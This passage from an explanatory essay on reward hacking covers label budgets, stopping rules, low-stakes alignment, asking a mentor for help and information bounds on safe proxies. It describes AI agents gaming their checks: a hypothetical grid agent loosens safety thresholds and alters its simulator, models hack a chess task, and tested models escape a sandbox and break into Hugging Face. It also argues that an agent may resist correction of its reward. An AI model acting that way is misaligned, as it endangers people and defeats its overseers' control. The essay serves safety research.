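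How many labels this takes depends on how small a difference the designers want to detect. If n answers from each of two policies are labelled, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

√[(variance under the first + variance under the second) / n]

In the three-answer example, true reward is 0.69 at β = 1.5 and −0.05 at β = 4. With 25 labels on each policy, the difference is 3.2 standard errors, so the collapse will usually be obvious. Those 50 labels take a physician about a day. Between β = 1.5 and β = 2, true reward falls by only 0.03. The designers would need about 3,600 labels on each policy, or 1,200 hours of grading in total, for that difference to equal two standard errors. Using the proxy with the best coefficient would only reduce the number of labels to about 3,300 on each policy.

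The second comparison is probably not worth making, because a designer who picks the wrong one of those two policies loses only 0.03, compared with 0.74 for missing the collapse.

Reweighting can greatly reduce the number of labels needed for fine comparisons when designers know how probable each answer is under each policy. They could label answers only from the policy at β = 1.5 and weight each label by how much more or less common that answer is at β = 2. Good answers are almost equally common under both policies, so most of the noise cancels and about 140 labels would be enough. With long texts and real training, the probability ratios can be extreme, and a few texts may dominate the result.

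True reward can also recover after it falls. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* reports cases of best-of-N in which true reward fell or stayed flat at low and middle values of N, then rose suddenly at higher ones. A designer who stopped at the first decline would miss the recovery. Designers can safely test higher values of N if they don't put the outputs to use, but each extra value needs more labels.

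Frequent checks also make false alarms more likely. If each check has a 5% chance of wrongly signalling a decline, 20 independent checks have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. *Who Drifted* (2026) addresses this problem for systems already in use, where an AI judge monitors quality and people label some of the outputs. It builds on e-values, which work like the money held by a gambler who starts with £1 and bets that quality has declined. If quality has not declined, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20, however many bets they place. Designers can therefore check after every label and act as soon as the total reaches £20.

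It also helps to fix the rule in advance, which OpenAI had not done when expert testers raised doubts about the GPT-4o update.

### Reusing the held-out set

Labels used to choose a checkpoint give a biased estimate of its true reward. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true reward of 0.69, with the same spread of answers as at β = 1.5, and an expert labels 25 answers from each. Each checkpoint's average has a standard error of about 0.12. Because of the winner's curse, the highest of the ten will be about 0.18 too high on average, so the chosen checkpoint will appear to score about 0.87.

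For clinical notes, designers might test every checkpoint on the same 25 transcripts. The physician still has to grade new notes each time, but designers can compare checkpoints more precisely because a difficult transcript tends to lower every checkpoint's score. The chosen checkpoint may just happen to suit those transcripts, in which case its score will overstate how well it does on others. Grading its notes on new transcripts removes this bias.

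Choosing among a modest number of checkpoints does limited damage. With normally distributed errors, going from ten checkpoints to 1,000 only about doubles the amount by which the chosen checkpoint's quality is overstated. The risk is greater when the same labels guide training, because training in effect searches through an enormous number of policies. Xia and colleagues' online method uses one set of true labels throughout training, and part of their bound on the resulting loss grows as √(v/n), where v measures how varied the possible policies are and n is the number of true labels. This dependence on v does not arise when estimating the quality of a single policy chosen in advance.

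A fresh batch of transcripts stays fresh only if designers accept its result. If they go back to training because they dislike the score, then test the next version on the same transcripts, they are using that batch for selection too.

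## Agents that can exploit an error before it is labelled

Relabelling, audits and stopping rules all respond to what the policy has already done. They may come too late for an agent that acts in the world and can work out in advance what the proxy will score highly.

Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes regular simulation tests of performance and risk. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the code keeps passing. The proxy reward rises, and so does the risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent that understands the grid could predict how these changes would affect its proxy reward without trying them first, and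 the designers might not discover their mistake until the blackout.

### The argument and its premises

Suppose the designers have a perfect but costly true reward, and experts keep labelling what the agent does while it learns. Five premises together still lead to a catastrophe:

1. Labels cover only a small part of what the agent could bring about.
2. Somewhere in the rest, the proxy scores a very harmful outcome above any good one.
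3. The agent can find this outcome by reasoning, without trying it first.
4. The agent picks the plan that it expects to earn the most proxy reward.
5. Carrying out the plan once does damage that no later label can undo.

If all five hold, labels help only if they cover the harmful outcome before the agent acts. The agent may also have a reason to prevent the correction, because designers who foresaw the harm would lower the outcome's score, and the agent would then expect less reward as measured by the current proxy. An agent that first exploited the proxy's errors might therefore later tamper with the reward process. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that a more accurate reward model may not prevent such tampering.

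Labels have limited coverage because they are expensive. It is harder to show that a proxy badly overrates something harmful. Image classifiers do make errors of this kind. If a program adjusts an image to maximize its "Dalmatian" score, the result is usually a strange pattern that doesn't look like a dog. A function that fits its training data may well score some odd input above every real example, because there are so many possible inputs. For language reward models, a search by Kwa and colleagues found a nonsense string that scored far above the average for ordinary text, but such a string is harmless. The outcome a proxy scores highest could also be only slightly worse than the best one.

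### What current systems do

Some earlier evidence suggested that very rare errors are fairly safe. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, the policy never exploited patterns that it hardly ever produced. If an exploit has a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in each sample, a training run of a million samples has only a 0.1% chance of producing it. But this protection depends on the agent learning by trial and error, because an agent that can reason about how its work will be scored doesn't need to find the exploit by chance.

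*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* says that older systems usually found exploits by accident, while newer models often reason about how they are being evaluated and then deliberately take actions, sometimes in several steps, that their designers would not want. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, researchers told language models to win against a chess engine. The reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 often hacked the task by default, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work. All four models are old by 2026 standards.

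Agents don't readily learn to exploit errors in every setting. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI tried many kinds of reinforcement learning on coding tasks with exploitable tests. Models learned to exploit the tests very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers explicitly prompted them to look for exploits. But a weaker model's good behaviour may not carry over to a stronger one, since Pan and colleagues found that true reward can fall abruptly once an agent passes some level of capability.

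The premise that agents choose plans for their proxy reward holds by design for some systems, such as a program that simulates many plans and carries out the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-N is a simple version of this. It is less clear whether the premise holds for a trained language model. Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, but the model may come to pursue something else that usually accompanied reward, or may have no definite goal. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually deploy models with fixed parameters, and that such models don't explicitly maximise a reward. It is an open question whether these models act as if they did.

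Harm can come before any grading, as an incident in July 2026 showed. OpenAI models under test escaped an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, this was a by-product of the models' attempts to solve a cybersecurity evaluation. In Stokel-Walker's (2026) article *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity, similarly thought the agent had cheated at its task rather than gone rogue.

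The incident fits only part of the argument, because there had been earlier signs of trouble and the missing judgement would have been easy to get. Agents had already misused an internal OpenAI system in May and caused an outage there in early July. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) points out that even an AI judge would have called the break-in wrong if asked, but that judgement never reached the program that checked the answers. OpenAI concluded that safeguards it already used in its products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe.

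Agents have found exploits by reasoning, and have done real harm in pursuit of a score. But none of these cases involves irreversible harm from an error that only a costly label could have exposed, so that combination is still theoretical.

### When no single decision matters much

Paul Christiano's post *low stakes alignment* describes when correcting errors afterwards is good enough. He calls a situation low-stakes if a few bad decisions would do little harm overall, so we care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. This requires, among other things, that AI systems can't corrupt the training process or take control of resources faster than retraining can change their behaviour.

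The formal version uses three quantities. Let ρ be the most that one decision can change the total value, assuming that every later decision is a good one. Let k be the number of decisions the system makes before training catches up with the latest data, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is a total value that falls short of a well-behaved system's by no more than about

ρ × k × √T

Suppose each decision is worth at most one point and k is 100. Ignoring constants, the allowed shortfall over a million decisions is 100,000 points, or 10% of the total at stake. Over 100 million decisions, it is a million points, or 1%. But if one decision could destroy a million points, the allowed shortfall would be larger than everything at stake, so the guarantee would be worthless.

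To argue that retraining can achieve this goal, Christiano starts with a system that always decides well and replaces its decisions one at a time with those of the real system. The total shortfall is the sum of the shortfalls from each replacement. Standard results on online learning bound this sum at about ρ√T when k is 1, provided the training problem is convex, meaning roughly that training can't get stuck in a false optimum. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem. Christiano expects a similar result for neural networks but has no proof.

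The argument also assumes that training applies a good objective to the decisions the system faces. When the true reward is costly, designers can label only a sample of those decisions, so errors last longer. As we saw, a physician who grades 48 notes in a day will probably see an error that affects 5% of notes. But if the system writes 1,000 notes a day, about 50 will contain the error by the end of that day. Those notes do little harm if doctors check every draft before using it, but if the system sets drug doses automatically, a single error could be fatal.

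Low stakes don't guarantee safety. Christiano warns that a situation could deteriorate through thousands of small changes, none of which people understand. A correct true reward prevents this only if the expert can recognise what each change contributes. One reader argues in a later comment on *low stakes alignment* that existing techniques are good enough to call the low-stakes problem solved. Wolf and colleagues' experiments with repeated relabelling support a weaker conclusion, since their policies still overoptimised slightly after four rounds.

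### Making the proxy harder to exploit

When stakes are high, improving the proxy may not be enough to prevent disastrous errors. A capable language model already has a lot of information about what people consider harmful, but its judgement would have to be reliable across everything the agent could bring about, and the agent is searching for cases where it fails. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* identifies an imbalance of information, in which a policy can get unlimited scores from the proxy while the proxy is trained on a limited supply of human labels of the true reward. A proxy that judged completely new situations as well as a careful expert might also have to reason about consequences so well that it could be dangerous itself.

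Detecting unfamiliar outcomes should be easier than judging whether they are good, because the detector only has to recognise that something is new. The designers could penalise any outcome it flags. The agent could still look for harmful outcomes that the detector misses, although that should be harder than fooling a reward model. A more serious problem is that some new outcomes are desirable, and an agent that loses reward whenever the world looks unfamiliar has a reason to stop the world from changing, even for the better.

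Learning a range of possible rewards instead of a single one has the same problem. If the agent maximises their average, any error they all share remains. If it plans for the worst of them, unfamiliar outcomes again look bad because some candidate reward will score them badly. The designers also need to know how uncertain to be about the reward, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* argues that they lack the information to judge this, just as they lacked the information to specify the reward.

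A KL penalty or another preference for familiar actions limits how far the agent searches, but we saw in the diabetes simulation that a series of nearly normal doses can still have an abnormal result. Designers could instead allow only plans that an expert has approved in full, but then the agent could do little that the expert hadn't already thought of.

Designers could also penalise the search for exploits itself, such as an attempt to read the reward model's parameters. This would work if they could tell such a search from ordinary efforts to earn a high score, but the agent would have a reason to disguise it.

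### Asking before acting

Labels can prevent a first mistake if the agent requests them in time. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that faces a series of situations. In each one, it can either act or ask a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, but the agent never observes this probability. The agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether.

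The product is a much stricter measure than an average. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps safely. Ordinary online learning requires the average loss per step to shrink towards zero, which allows any number of disasters if they become rare enough. Plaut and colleagues require the agent's total chance of avoiding catastrophe to approach the mentor's, and they also want requests for help to become rare.

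Their first result is negative. In general, an agent whose requests become rare can do arbitrarily badly in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. This is true even under an assumption they call local generalisation, which limits the cost of copying what the mentor did in a similar situation:

loss in safety ≤ L × distance between the two situations

If L is 2 and the distance is 0.01, copying could raise the risk of catastrophe by up to two percentage points. An agent that copied 100 times at that distance could have an 87% chance of causing a catastrophe. To stay safe for longer, it needs help even in situations closer to those it already knows.

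The positive result holds when the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. For some classes, the situations must also be unpredictable enough that an adversary can't choose each one exactly. Under these conditions, the extra risk and the rate at which the agent asks for help both shrink to zero over time. An agent that can ask for help can therefore learn a task despite catastrophic risk if it could learn the same task without that risk.

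The guarantee has a gap that matters for planning agents, because Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with the mentor on the same series of situations. If the grid agent loosens the safety thresholds, nothing may happen at first, but later there could be an overload that even the mentor couldn't handle. Under this comparison, the overload wouldn't count as the agent's failure, although the mentor would never have let it arise. The guarantee also requires the agent to follow the rule for asking, and an agent that treats its proxy as certain has no reason to ask.

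*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* proposes rewarding agents for reporting impossible tasks. It focuses on these tasks because some in the Hugging Face incident lacked files that the agents needed, so they could succeed only by cheating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also discusses difficult tasks that offer no safe way out. Under the proposal, an agent could appeal, attach evidence that others can check, and state the probability that the appeal will succeed. Cheap automatic judges would decide the clear cases and pass the rest to more expensive ones, and a human would decide any that remained.

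The agent's penalty would be the square of the difference between its stated probability and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. If an appeal has a 30% chance of succeeding, an agent that says 30% has an average penalty of 0.21, and one that says 90% has an average penalty of 0.57. The agent therefore minimizes its expected penalty by reporting its true estimate. To catch agents that stay silent when they should appeal, designers would force appeals at random moments and set some tasks they know to be impossible. The proposal is untested, and it can't help with an error that the agent has no incentive to report.

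### How much information a safe proxy needs

Marklund and colleagues ask how much information a proxy would have to contain if designers fixed it in advance. In their model, the true reward lies between −1 and 1 and depends only on the final outcome. The designers write the proxy using information about the true reward, but without knowing what the agent will be able to achieve. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

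The threshold for catastrophe, s, lies between two baselines. The upper baseline is the value of acting without information, as the untrained robot does when it falls over. The lower baseline is the value a capable agent would produce by maximising a reward that contains no information. Marklund and colleagues expect a wide gap, because a capable agent with an arbitrary goal would rearrange the world into something people don't want.

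Let q be the value from maximising an uninformative reward plus half its standard deviation, and let a be the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome on purpose, averaged over possible environments. To reach the threshold, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

(1/a) × [s × log₂(s/q) + (1 − s) × log₂((1 − s)/(1 − q))]

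When a = 10⁻⁶, q = 0.01 and s = 0.5, the bracket is about 2.3, which gives the 2.3 million bits mentioned earlier.

A simplified case shows why 1/a multiplies the result. In it, all outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be achievable. The agent will take the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. If 1% of outcomes are good, the designers need about 2.3 bits of information about the group to make this choice good half the time. They don't know which group it will be, so they need that much for each of the million groups.

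This depends heavily on the designers not knowing which group is achievable. If they knew, a few bits would be enough. Engineers who write a reward for a grid agent know a lot about grids, but less about what a much more capable agent could do with one.

The result also depends on most outcomes being nearly worthless. If q were 0.4 instead of 0.01, the bound would fall from 2.3 million bits to about 29,000. A low q is plausible for an agent powerful enough to reshape the world, but less so for one that can only write notes. Marklund and colleagues support this assumption with informal examples rather than a derivation.

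Even 2.3 million bits is less than 300 kilobytes. That would be a lot to collect from physicians one comparison at a time, but the theorem covers information from any source, including the human writing that language models train on. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger. They suggest that describing a single safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the designers might need millions or billions of descriptions in case some outcomes can't be achieved. With s at 0.5, q would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion for the bracket in the formula to reach one terabyte.

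When the theorem groups equally valued outcomes, the bound depends on which outcomes are achievable together. If similar outcomes are always achievable together or not at all, as Marklund and colleagues assume in their discussion, grouping them doesn't change a. But if each group contains ten million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being achievable, then nearly every group contains an achievable outcome, a is close to 1 for groups, and the bound falls to about 2.3 bits. Real cases probably lie between these extremes, but nobody has measured where.

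### Limiting capability

The theorem applies to an agent that maximises a fixed proxy without restraint. Goldilocks' Law, their more hopeful result, covers gentler optimisation. For the proof, Marklund and colleagues construct a proxy from a small multiple η of the true reward plus random noise. The agent starts by choosing at random among the policies that look best without any information, and then tilts its choice exponentially towards higher proxy reward. At first, its average true reward rises at a rate of

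η × (variance of true value among those policies)

The noise drops out because it is independent of the true reward and averages zero. The rate is positive whenever some policies have a higher true reward than others, so a little optimisation is better than none.

The theorem guarantees an improvement over the baseline, but the improvement could be tiny. This is weaker than the claim in the paper's summary that the right limit on capability "yields valuable outcomes". The theorem also concerns a proxy chosen for its harmless errors. Optimising a proxy like Wahi's proxy B, which overrates the most common output, lowers true reward from the start.

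The theorem also does not give the right amount of pressure. Designers would have to find it by testing the agent at different levels of pressure and evaluating its behaviour at each level with the true reward. If the agent could do irreversible harm, the tests have to take place where a failure would not cause such harm, such as in a simulation or a sealed environment. The agent must also be unable to escape that environment or to behave differently because it recognises the test.

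Marklund and colleagues also suggest continually updating the proxy. People could give feedback as the agent acts, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is uncertain about and learn people's wishes from its surroundings. Their theorem doesn't apply to such a system because it assumes a proxy fixed in advance. For the grid agent, though, feedback on a blackout comes too late to prevent it, and the agent would have to ask about the thresholds before changing them.
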